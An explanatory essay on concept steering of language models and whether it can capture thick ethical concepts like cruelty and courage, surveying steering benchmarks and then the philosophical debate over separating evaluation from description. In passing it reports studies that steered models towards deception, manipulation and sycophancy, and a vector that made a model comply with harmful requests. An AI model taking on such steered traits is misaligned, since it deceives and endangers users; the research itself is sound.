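# Can concept steering handle thick ethical concepts such as cruelty, honesty and courage?

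## What are concept steering and thick ethical concepts?

Concept steering is a way of changing what a language model writes by altering its internal state, the numbers it computes with while it runs. A researcher finds a vector (a long list of numbers) that stands for some concept and adds it to the internal state, which makes the model's text tend towards that concept. The prompt and the trained weights don't change. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a component of the internal state of their model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge.

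In moral philosophy, a thick ethical concept is one that both evaluates and describes. Cruelty, courage and honesty are the usual examples. Calling someone cruel condemns them and also gives fairly specific information about how they behaved. The concept of a bridge only describes. Whether a method that works for bridges also works for cruelty therefore depends on both the method and the kind of concept cruelty is.

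### Hidden states and directions

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Braun (2026) describes the steps in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, so "cat" might become 1777. The model looks up the vector for each number, which often has more than a thousand entries, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens and outputs a new vector of the same length. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

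A hidden state is the vector that a model produces for one token after one layer. Steering works because later layers compute from this vector, so if a researcher changes it after layer 15, the change affects the computation from layer 16 onwards. Hidden states also depend on context. The word "bad" gets a different hidden state in a complaint than in the reply "not too bad actually", and evaluation in ordinary language depends heavily on this kind of context.

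Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a model's hidden states. The further a hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this linear representation hypothesis with "furriness", a direction along which inputs about furry things would score highly. The weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way, has a good deal of support, but the strong version, that all concepts do, has known counterexamples. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

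According to Lee and colleagues, the claim that a concept has a direction is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and set of texts. For example, one group of researchers studied "gender" with word pairs such as king and queen, while another used sentences about nurses, so the two groups may not have found the same thing. Claims about "the cruelty direction" need the same qualification.

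### One steering run, step by step

A simple example of concept steering is steering a model towards responses that contain emojis. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this as one of 150 concepts.

The researcher first collects contrasting texts: Fan and colleagues generated 50 samples with each concept and 50 without. The model processes all of them, and the researcher records the hidden states at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

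$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{with}}$ is the average hidden state over the texts with the concept, and $\bar{h}_{\text{without}}$ is the average over the texts without it. The steering vector $v$ is the difference in means, so whatever the two groups share on average, such as being in English, cancels out.

Next come two choices: the layer $L$ at which to intervene and the steering strength $\alpha$. Middle layers are a common choice, and for sentiment the effect of steering peaks there. While the model generates its answer, the researcher replaces the hidden state at layer $L$ with

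$$\tilde{h}^{(L)} = h^{(L)} + \alpha v$$

at every step, and then reads the output. With the prompt "What is machine learning?" and a small $\alpha$, the model gives an ordinary definition without emojis. A suitable $\alpha$ yields a definition with emojis in it, and a large one yields a row of emojis where the answer should be. The suitable range differs a great deal from concept to concept. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way and suppresses the concept.

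Steered output can be fluent but badly unsuited to the situation. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built a software framework for steering, describe a model asked to comfort Alice, whose dog has died. Without steering, the model offers condolences. With a vector for positive sentiment added, it tells her that losing a pet is "a very special and joyful occasion". The vector made the tone positive when Alice needed sympathy, which is a discouraging precedent for moral concepts, where much depends on whether a response fits the case.

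### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

Two other tools can supply the direction. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to tell, from a hidden state alone, whether the text has the concept. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state and converts the result into a probability, $\sigma(w^{\top}h)$. The weights $w$ form a vector pointing from "without" towards "with", so the researcher can add $w$ to hidden states just as they would add a difference in means. On two of the three models that Fan and colleagues tested, the probe's vector needed roughly twenty times the strength of the difference in means for a comparable effect, so a steering strength means little unless the vector is also specified.

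A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end. Nobody tells it which concept to look for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states out of a stock of directions while using only a few at a time. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, write the standard form as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

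The input $x$ is a hidden state and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the entries of $f(x)$ give the amount of each. The function $\sigma$, which is different from the probe's, keeps most of those amounts at zero. People then name a direction, or feature, after examining what it responds to or what it does when added. Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way.

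The sparse autoencoder also offers a way to see what a difference in means contains. Suppose that each hidden state is roughly a sum of feature directions $d_k$ in amounts $a_k$, plus a constant. Averaging and subtracting then gives

$$v \approx \sum_k \left(\bar{a}_k^{+} - \bar{a}_k^{-}\right) d_k$$

where the bars mark averages over the texts with and without the concept. Every feature that is more common in one group than in the other enters the vector, in proportion to the gap, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

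Hiramatsu and colleagues found such mixtures in practice. They contrasted biomedical questions and answers with general-purpose ones, which should give a vector for medicine, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. At one layer of the model Llama 3.1 8B, they isolated four interpretable parts. Three were clinical treatment terms, references to research studies, and immunology vocabulary. The fourth was frequent use of the word "patients", so part of the vector for medicine represented the use of a single word.

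In a more extreme case, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied a small model that could not recognise contradictions. Told that Alice is married to Bob, it accepted that Alice is married to Alice. Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the model's successes minus its failures, and adding it on the problem cases alone raised accuracy there to 100%. But when they added it on problems the model already solved, where the conclusion does follow, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now answered "contradiction" where there was none. The model's successes on contradictions had almost always coincided with giving that label, so the subtraction had captured the label. The result may not carry over to moral concepts, since the task was logic and the intervention came late in the network, but it shows that a vector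 can correct the cases a model gets wrong while carrying little more than a word.

### Descriptive, thin and thick concepts

Bridge, gold and water are descriptive concepts. People use them to classify things without praising or condemning them, and a person can call something a bridge whatever they feel about it.

Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, express an evaluation with little or no description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of Jane, who calls Max good. A listener learns that she thinks well of him but learns hardly anything about what he is like.

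Now suppose that Max calls Jane courageous. He is both praising her and describing her as willing to face risk. Courage is a thick concept, meaning that its use normally involves both evaluation and substantial description. Cruelty is also a thick concept, but with the opposite valence (whether an evaluation is positive or negative). The descriptive part limits where a thick concept applies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a bad act is selfish only if it also gives the agent's own interests some priority over those of others. Similarly, tax fraud may be seriously wrong without being cruel.

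"Honest" is less clearly a thick term. It could simply describe someone who says what they believe, and the philosopher Frank Jackson suggested that it may be vague whether the term is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. Honesty is a standard target of steering research, but if it is barely thick, success in steering it would be weaker evidence about thick concepts in general.

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, for concepts such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. He described these concepts as both action-guiding and world-guided. They are action-guiding because when one applies, it often gives someone a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. They are world-guided because people can apply them rightly or wrongly, and those who have acquired the concept can agree on whether it fits a new situation.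 Williams thought that a very general concept such as right guides action but is not guided by the world.

Philosophers have contested most of this. Those who believe in objective moral facts will say that the world also settles whether an act is right. Samuel Scheffler argued that a two-way division oversimplifies, because concepts such as fairness, autonomy and consent are hard to classify as either thick or thin. Williams later agreed that thickness comes in degrees. Scanlon's *Thickness and Theory* (2003) raises a different objection, based on Williams's claim that nobody can follow the use of a thick concept without grasping its evaluative point. If Williams is right, Scanlon argues, the evaluative outlook helps determine where the concept applies, so the world alone does not guide its use.

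These objections concern which concepts count as thick and why, but "cruel" and "courageous" remain clear cases. The rough definition above is enough for asking about steering. Its use of "normally" leaves open whether the evaluation is part of what "cruel" means or only part of how people use the word.

### Two senses of "disentangling"

Both literatures use the word "disentangling", and they mean different things by it.

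In philosophy, disentangling a thick concept means splitting it into a description and an evaluation. The usage comes from John McDowell, who asked in 1981 whether one can isolate, for any value concept, a feature of the world that exists regardless of anyone's experience of value. Philosophers still disagree about whether thick concepts can be split this way, which is a question about the concepts themselves and what a person must understand to use them.

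In machine learning, disentangling means finding directions that one can change independently. *Representation Learning* (2012), a widely read review, made it a goal to separate the factors that vary in data, such as the lighting, shapes and materials that produce an image. Under the definition in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024), changing one dimension of a disentangled representation changes only one factor. A common example, used in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), is colour and shape, since repainting an object does not change its shape.

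According to Braun, two directions are independent only if they are orthogonal (at right angles). Otherwise, a step along one is also a step along the other, and steering one attribute changes another, an effect called spillover. For example, one happiness vector also made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Hiramatsu and colleagues use a looser condition than Braun's. They require only that the parts of a vector be interpretable and have distinguishable effects on the output, and do not claim that the parts are orthogonal.

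Separating two directions in a model does not show that a concept can be split the same way. A model might have completely independent directions for suffering and for disapproval, and it would still be an open question whether cruelty is just the two combined. Conversely, a model can entangle concepts that are distinct. In some word embeddings (fixed vectors for single words), taking "doctor", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "nurse". Associations in the training text entangle gender and profession there, although being a woman is not part of the concept of a nurse.

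### What a cruelty vector might carry

Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred passages about cruelty (a boy torments a cat, a guard humiliates a prisoner) and a few hundred ordinary passages, then takes the difference in means. The two groups differ in several ways. The cruelty passages contain far more suffering that one being inflicts on another, more bad conduct of every kind, and more uses of words like "cruel", "vicious" and "heartless". They also describe instances of cruelty, which may or may not be something beyond these other differences.

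The vector might represent any of these, or a blend. If it represents the infliction of suffering, it should also steer the model towards dentists and surgeons. A vector for general badness would also steer it towards forgers and tax cheats, and a vector for the word would make the model use "cruel" more often without changing its judgements about conduct. Only a vector for the concept itwould distinguish a torturer's use of a knife from a surgeon's. Yet all four could produce a bully if the researcher asks the steered model for a story set in a schoolyard.

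## On which concepts has steering been tested, and are abstract ones harder?

Researchers have steered a much wider range of targets than the bridges and cities in the famous demonstrations, and the evidence that abstract concepts such as cruelty or courage are harder to steer is weak. How researchers score steered text matters at least as much as which concepts they choose. Under the scoring used in published tests, the schoolyard bully would count as a success whichever of the four vectors produced it.

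### Landmarks, feature labels and single words

In the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic's researchers clamped the bridge feature, holding its activation at a chosen value while the model ran, rather than adding a fixed vector. The effect was vivid, but a test on one concept doesn't show how often steering succeeds across concepts.

For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 concepts at a time from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists short labels, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", for the features of sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. The labels were written automatically, and the researchers warn that such labels are biased towards single tokens and miss high-level abstractions. Fan and colleagues later declined to use the list because many of its entries were too specific to suit a wide range of prompts.

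For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and the researchers set these against 72 ordinary responses. They built vectors from the two groups by several methods and steered two Gemma models on everyday instructions. Another language model then judged each output, awarding 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

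$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{s_{\text{concept}}} + \dfrac{1}{s_{\text{instruction}}} + \dfrac{1}{s_{\text{fluency}}}}$$

with $S = 0$ if any of the three is 0. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. One that is full of the concept but ignores the question gets nothing.

Asking for the concept in the prompt did far better than most steering, with an average score of 0.894 out of 2. The difference in means scored 0.239, sparse autoencoder features 0.165 and probes 0.098. The researchers' own steering method, which learns to detect and steer a concept together, scored 0.543. The probe results show that a direction can be very good for detecting a concept but nearly useless for producing it. Probes scored 0.940 at detection, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, almost level with the difference in means at 0.942.

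Research on introspection uses simpler targets, usually single words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took 50 random words, among them "dust", "poetry" and "secrecy". For each word, he recorded a Claude model's hidden state on the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this vector while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the word in about 20% of trials. They reported no injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey compared categories of words, Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "peace" and "betrayal".

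*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up that tested 500 words on the model Gemma 3 27B, found some evidence of the opposite. The words that the model detected most often tended to be concrete and rich in sensory associations, such as "garlic" and "scorpions". It never detected 63 of the words, including some abstract ones ("irony", "karma", "skepticism") and some concrete ones ("pillows", "silk").

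*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a third pattern in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When the researchers injected "truth", the model identified it 95.6% of the time, but it hardly ever identified "cats" or "bread". However, it also guessed "truth" in about a third of the cases where they had injected something else, so part of that score reflects a bias toward that answer.

These experiments measure whether a model reports the injected word, but a vector can influence the text even when the model doesn't report it. After an injection of "irony", Gemma denied detecting anything but described feeling "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke". The disagreement over abstract words is therefore about reporting, and is little evidence of which words steer well.

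The famous demonstrations of steering mostly used concrete nouns, but the wider research has tested other kinds of concept. AxBench used descriptions of textual patterns, and the introspection experiments mixed abstract words such as "justice" with concrete ones such as "garlic". *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) used 512 concepts covering fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place, with no category for physical objects.

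### Does abstractness make steering harder?

One study did find that concrete concepts steer more strongly. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 24 concepts in 12 pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, Piano and Dinosaur, and Freedom and Justice. They built each direction from a handful of Chinese and English sentences, some of which described the concept without naming it ("the city where the Eiffel Tower stands"). They then added it in proportion to the size of the hidden state:

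$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat{d}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, so $c = 0.5$ always means a push half as long as the hidden state. This makes strengths comparable between models. The score was the change in $\log p(T) - \log p(C)$ on neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is", where $T$ stands for words tied to the target and $C$ for words tied to its partner. A concept passed only if its own direction raised this difference, its partner's direction lowered it, and random directions did neither.

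On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for persons, 14.6 for cities, 8.2 for animals and 7.5 for abstractions. This is weak evidence that abstract concepts are harder to steer, because the test covered only 24 concepts in five categories, so each average rests on about five. Animals are also as concrete as pianos, yet they scored barely higher than abstractions. The way concepts were paired may also have affected the results, because the score subtracts the probability of one concept from that of the other. Texts about freedom often mention justice, so a vector for freedom probably raises the probability of both, whereas a vector for pianos is unlikely to raise the probability of dinosaurs.

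A much larger experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests the opposite. They sorted 150 concepts into three levels of 50. Low-level concepts concern the surface of the text, such as emojis, capital letters or bold type. Mid-level concepts are things a response does, such as asking a clarifying question or giving an explicit warning. High-level concepts include taking on the persona of a caring peer and mentioning machine learning.

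Fan and colleagues steered three small models towards every concept on 50 prompts, using 45 strengths for the difference in means and 18 for the probe, for a total of about 1.4 million outputs. A language model labelled each output as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful (the answer is coherent and includes the concept) or over-steered (the answer is no longer coherent). Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. They also left out cases where the unsteered answer already contained the concept.

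As in the emoji example, success rises with steering strength and then falls. These are the success rates for the difference in means, pooled over all strengths.

| Model | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

The percentages are low partly because they include steering strengths that were far too weak or too strong. The order is more informative, with low-level concepts last by a wide margin on every model, and the probe produced the same order. Fan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors capture surface features less well than richer meanings. Some targets are also harder to meet than others, since a response can mention machine learning in one phrase but has to get every word right to be in capital letters.

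Fan and colleagues mostly use "high-level" to mean that a concept shapes the whole response. Freedom and cruelty are abstract in another sense, since nobody can point to them as they can to a piano. The levels do not isolate this second kind of abstractness, and the high-level examples are a persona and a topic. The results are evidence against the idea that steering only works for simple, visible targets, but they do not show how well it would work for a moral concept.

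Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested concepts closer to ethical ones. Their 50 behaviours include deception, manipulation and sycophancy, along with personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, formatting habits and public figures. They steered Llama 3.1 8B using the difference in means between responses to prompts that encouraged a behaviour and responses to prompts that discouraged it, a method from research on "persona vectors" for character traits. A language model scored how strongly each output showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100, and they compared steering with telling Llama what role to play.

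| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked much better for agreeableness than for pirates, even though agreeableness is more abstract, which suggests that abstract targets are not harder. Bas and Novak argue that steering shifts dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. A model needs facts about Marie Curie to impersonate her, and adding a vector does not make it use those facts. If they are right, cruelty and courage look promising as targets, since both are at least partly dispositions.

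These results call for caution, partly because steering did a lot of damage. Across all behaviours, average relevance to the question fell to 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted, and coherence fell to 49.3 from about 88. The ranking is also less stable than the table suggests. In a separate experiment with steering strengths from 1 to 20, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner.

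Albert Einstein appears in both this study and the one by Wu, Zhao and Chen. The concept is equally concrete in both, but the difficulty of steering depended on the task. Wu, Zhao and Chen found persons among the easiest concepts to steer, because they tested whether words connected with Einstein became more likely. Bas and Novak found public figures the hardest category, because the model had to speak convincingly as Einstein.

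### How the method changes the ranking

A concept can also look unsteerable because of how the researcher built the vector. In an experiment by Davarmanesh and colleagues, every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, which mark where the model's reply begins. A researcher can take the vector from the hidden state at any of them. When the vector came from the third token, steering succeeded for about 10% of fears and 99% of moods. When it came from the first, steering succeeded for 74.5% of fears and 72.5% of moods.

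To fix this, they chose a token separately at each layer, picking the one that drew most on the part of the prompt that introduced the concept. They also changed how they trained the vector and which layers they steered. With all three changes, steering Llama 3.1 8B succeeded for about 95% of the 512 concepts, compared with less than half for earlier methods. A failure to steer cruelty with one method would therefore be weak evidence that cruelty is hard to steer.

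The choice of layer and strength causes a similar problem. Wu, Zhao and Chen first used a common procedure, steering Qwen3 models of increasing size at one fixed layer and one fixed strength in raw units, and larger models appeared easier to steer. The procedure produced this trend, because the same raw strength is a large push in one model and a small one in another, and the fixed layer was too early for all of them. When they chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested those settings on the rest, between 71% and 100% of concepts passed on every model up to 14 billion parameters, with no significant trend with size. Comparing concepts rather than models at one fixed setting has the same weakness, since the setting may suit some concepts better than others.

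*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers an explanation of why steering works for some concepts and not others. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which token the model would output if it stopped there. Billa measured how often that token was the correct answer at each layer for 24 two-way distinctions. The highest accuracy at any layer predicted well how far steering could raise the probability of a target answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Distinctions between continents reached an accuracy of 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 on Llama 8B. Distinctions between odd and even numbers mostly stayed below 0.05, and steering typically moved the probability by less than 0.01.

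The reasoning is short. Write $C$ for the output step, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token. Since $C$ is roughly linear,

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

so adding a direction $d$ changes each token's score by about the amount that $C(d)$ assigns to it. If $C(d)$ gives the target word a high score, steering makes that word more likely. If $C(d)$ points at unrelated words, the same push does something unpredictable. This also helps to explain why good probes can steer badly. A probe could classify Billa's examples with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect, because the concept was present in a form that the output step could not yet use.

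On this account, a concept's abstractness matters less than whether its direction aligns with the words that express it. A cruelty vector should therefore be fairly easy to find, since English has a common word for cruelty. But a vector that promotes the word "cruel" would score well on the test even if it encoded nothing else. Billa's experiments also involve only single-token answers, while justifying the claim that someone is cruel usually requires a longer account of what happened.

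### What a success score leaves out

Studies measure success in different ways, and the results can conflict. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) compared two measures on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks, or experts, at each layer. They steered the model by pushing tokens towards the experts that a concept's words normally use, rather than by adding a vector. For money, this made money words 3.6 times as likely as pushing tokens towards random experts did. Yet only about 1% of the words the model wrote were money words, no more than with the random experts.

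The method differs from adding a vector, but the same lesson about measurement applies, because Wu, Zhao and Chen report changes in probability for Freedom and Justice, and these may not show up in the text. Such changes sometimes do show up, as in one of their examples, where a Paris direction turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower.

The other large studies score the text itself for whether the concept appears. AxBench and Fan et al. also require the answer to be coherent and on topic. None of these scores measures whether the model has applied the concept to the right things.

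Suppose a researcher steers a model towards cruelty and asks it to describe a visit to the dentist. One answer describes a dentist who keeps drilling because he enjoys the patient's screams. Another describes a careful dentist doing a routine filling, and calls him cruel because it hurts. AxBench's judge could give both answers full marks, since they are fluent, describe a visit to the dentist and contain cruelty. But the second answer misuses the concept, as one would expect if the steering vector represented the infliction of suffering, or just the word "cruel".

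AxBench includes a check of this kind for recognising concepts, but not for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues added passages that use a related word in a different sense. For example, a test for river banks might include passages about savings banks, and a method would lose marks for confusing the two. A similar check for steering would only catch confusions between two senses of a word. It would miss the mistake of someone who calls the careful dentist cruel, because they are using the word in its ordinary sense but applying it to the wrong case.

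Bas and Novak point out that a language model acting as judge may prefer exaggerated, caricature-like outputs because the trait is easier to detect in them. This hardly matters when steering toward a pirate, but an exaggerated portrait of courage can easily become a portrait of recklessness.

Experiments with landmarks did not need such a check. When Billa steered a model towards Paris, it completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". This false completion counted as a success because the aim was to make Paris appear where it did not belong. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration worked the same way. But steering a model to find cruelty everywhere does not give it a better grasp of cruelty.

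Researchers can test whether steering makes a model apply a concept correctly, at least for some concepts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes vectors for relations such as "antonym", which is about as abstract as a concept can be. The researchers took the vector from English examples and added it to Llama 3.1 70B on prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. The vector steered the model towards the Spanish antonym of the given word, rather than an English antonym or a translation. The effect was weaker than in the original test, which presented the concepts in English. Still, a vector that merely promoted certain words could not have done this, because the right answer changes with every prompt.

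In that experiment, researchers could use a dictionary to settle what the opposite of a word was, but a test of courage would have no equivalent reference. To score a model's use of "courageous", researchers would first need cases sorted into courageous and reckless, and people who share the concept may still disagree about some of them.

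## Can the evaluation in a thick concept be separated from the description?

People who share the concept of courage can usually tell a courageous act from a reckless one, even in unfamiliar situations. If they do this by recognising a certain kind of behaviour and separately approving of it, then someone who cared nothing for courage could learn to recognise the behaviour without approving of it. McDowell argued in 1981 that nobody could do this, and much of the later debate about thick concepts responds to his argument.

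### McDowell's outsider

McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who wants to learn the word for it. Suppose the word is "chaste". The outsider need not admire sexual restraint, and she does not try to understand why the community does. She only observes which people and acts they call chaste and looks for what these have in common. To succeed, she must master the word's extension, the set of things it applies to, well enough to predict how the community will use the word in new cases and notice when she has misapplied it.

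Slightly simplified from the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a thick concept consists of an evaluation plus a description that fits exactly the things the concept applies to, then someone could master its extension without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could master its extension without understanding the evaluation.
3. Therefore, the concept does not consist of an evaluation plus a description of that kind.

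Examples make the second premise appealing. Suppose the outsider has heard the community call a dance, a joke and a dress lewd, and now has to predict whether they will call a nude statue in a church lewd. Knowing how much skin is bare won't help her much, but she can make a good guess if she understands what bothers them about the dance. She can understand their attitude without sharing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought that an anthropologist could learn such a word, but only if she could "grasp imaginatively" its evaluative point.

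The moral philosopher R. M. Hare rejected the second premise. He thought that an outsider could observe how new cases resemble old ones and apply the word accordingly. He also thought that speakers can remove the evaluation from a thick word by putting it in scare quotes or using a certain tone of voice, which leaves a neutral concept with the same extension. One objection is that a person who puts "chaste" in scare quotes already understands the ordinary word. Someone might still acquire the neutral concept without ever meeting the community, but this is only a possibility until there is an example.

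### What the argument rules out

Separability is the view that a thick concept has an evaluative component and a descriptive component, which can at least in principle be separated. On the simplest version, "cruel" means "bad" plus a description of how the person behaved. Inseparability is the view that a thick concept can't be divided into these components, so no combination of "bad" and a description means the same as "cruel".

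McDowell's argument is directed at a third claim, descriptive equivalence, rather than at either of these. Descriptive equivalence is the claim that for every thick concept there is, or could be, a purely descriptive concept that has the same extension and that a person could understand on its own. Some derogatory words do work like this. *From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka 2009) gives the example of "Kraut", which applies to Germans and adds contempt for them. An outsider who can tell who is German can predict whom a bigot will call by that word without understanding the bigotry. If McDowell's second premise is true, "chaste" and "courageous" do not work like this.

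Separability does not require descriptive equivalence, however. Let $D$ be the set of things that fit the description in a thick concept, $E$ the set of things that deserve the evaluation, and $T$ the set of things that the concept applies to. On a very crude version of separability,

$$T = D \cap E$$

Although the two components are distinct here, $T$ is the same set as $D$ only if everything that fits the description also deserves the evaluation. Otherwise, an outsider who learns the description will apply the term to too many things. If "courageous" combines the description "accepts danger" with the evaluation "good", the outsider will count a man who risks his life for a small coin as courageous, but the community won't, because they see nothing good in what he does.

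This version is too crude. Someone who speeds through traffic to deliver a generous present does something good and accepts danger, but is not courageous, because the danger isn't what makes the act good. A better analysis must connect the two components. Still, even the crude version shows that the first premise of McDowell's argument does not cover every form of separability. An inseparabilist could also accept descriptive equivalence, which would be unusual but consistent, and would then face the same argument.

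McDowell was not mainly concerned with thick concepts. According to *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011), his opponents were Hare and J. L. Mackie, whom he took to believe that people project values onto a value-free world. On this view, a person who applies any value concept, thick or thin, detects some value-free feature and then reacts to it. McDowell doubted that there is always such a feature.

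This doubt is known as the shapelessness thesis, which says that the things an evaluative concept applies to share no unifying similarity that a person could grasp without evaluation. Margaret Little points out that a person can be cruel by kicking a dog, by making fun of someone who is easily hurt, or by forgetting to put a friend on the guest list. It is hard to say what these acts have in common, or why causing the pain of a spinal tap is not cruel, without using the word "cruel". If the thesis is true, the outsider fails because she is looking for a descriptive pattern that doesn't exist.

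McDowell argued that shapelessness is compatible with a principle most moral philosophers accept, that two acts cannot differ in value without differing in some other way. The principle requires some descriptive difference between any cruel act and any act that is not cruel, but it need not be the same difference each time. A guard who withholds water from a thirsty prisoner may be cruel, while a nurse who withholds it from a patient before surgery is not. The difference between these two cases may be unrelated to the difference between teasing a shy person and teasing an old friend.

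The evidence for shapelessness is weaker than the examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* draws a comparison with pain. Pain is plausibly a descriptive concept, yet it may be impossible to say what all instances of pain have in common, across all the creatures that feel it, without using the concept of pain. So if people can't say what cruel acts have in common without using "cruel", it doesn't follow that the common feature is evaluative. Roberts uses the shapelessness thesis to explain inseparability, but she grants that there is no decisive argument for or against the thesis.

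### Analyses without a descriptive equivalent

Several separabilists have tried to explain how a thick concept could contain a description and an evaluation without having a descriptive equivalent. Stephan Burton proposed in 1992 that a thick term means "good (or bad) in virtue of some particular instance of $D$", where $D$ is a description. Calling an act courageous then means that it is good in some respect because of this particular instance of standing firm despite great personal risk. Another instance of standing firm may not be good at all, depending on details that the meaning of "courageous" leaves out. Similarly, taking a benefit may not be selfish if two other people could each have had one as large, but may be selfish if seven could have. An outsider who understands only the description cannot tell which instances the term applies to.

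Burton's proposal escapes McDowell's argument only if no rule can state which instances of standing firm are good. Roberts points out that if there were such a rule, one could add it to the description. The longer description would then have the same extension as "courageous", and McDowell's argument would apply again. But without such a rule, one act might be good because of certain features while another act with those features was not good because of them. Hare and many other separabilists reject this. Burton's proposal also risks circularity, since it has to explain what makes some instances count without relying on a prior grasp of courage.

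Elstein and Hurka avoid this problem with two patterns of analysis. Both keep the principle that what makes one thing good makes anything like it good. In the first pattern, the meaning of a thick term gives only the general type of feature that matters, and identifying the specific features requires evaluation. Their example is "distributively just". Roughly, a distribution is just if it is good and has certain features, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The meaning does not specify those features.

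One attraction of this analysis is that it makes sense of disagreement. Suppose one person thinks a just distribution gives everyone an equal share and another thinks it rewards merit. If "just" meant "equal, and good for being so" to the first person and "proportional to merit, and good for being so" to the second, they would be using different concepts. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, they share one concept and disagree about which features make a distribution good. An outsider can learn that "just" in this sense applies only to distributions, and so not to helping a stranger. But she can't tell which distributions the community will call just unless she knows what they value.

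The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had already objected to this kind of analysis. He could not see how a term could have "not enough descriptive meaning" to fix its extension, since any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term. Elstein and Hurka agree that the description in "distributively just" fixes an extension by itself, but that extension contains all distributions, and the concept applies only to some of them. This seems a complete answer, since a description can limit what a concept could apply to without determining exactly what it does apply to.

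The second pattern is for virtues and vices. Elstein and Hurka analyze a courageous act as, roughly, one that is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. This analysis contains two evaluations: a global one that commends the act as a whole, and an embedded one, within the description, that applies to the agent's goal.

Elstein and Hurka illustrate the difference with the Spartans at Thermopylae, who died resisting the Persian invasion of Greece. To call them courageous, one has to judge that Greek civilisation was worth the sacrifice, which evaluates their goal and not what they did. That judgment also has consequences unrelated to courage, because if Greek civilisation was worth preserving in war, it was worth preserving in peace. A person who dies rather than hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy, because a nickel isn't worth a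 life. An outsider who doesn't know what the community considers worth dying for can't tell which acts it would call courageous and which foolhardy.

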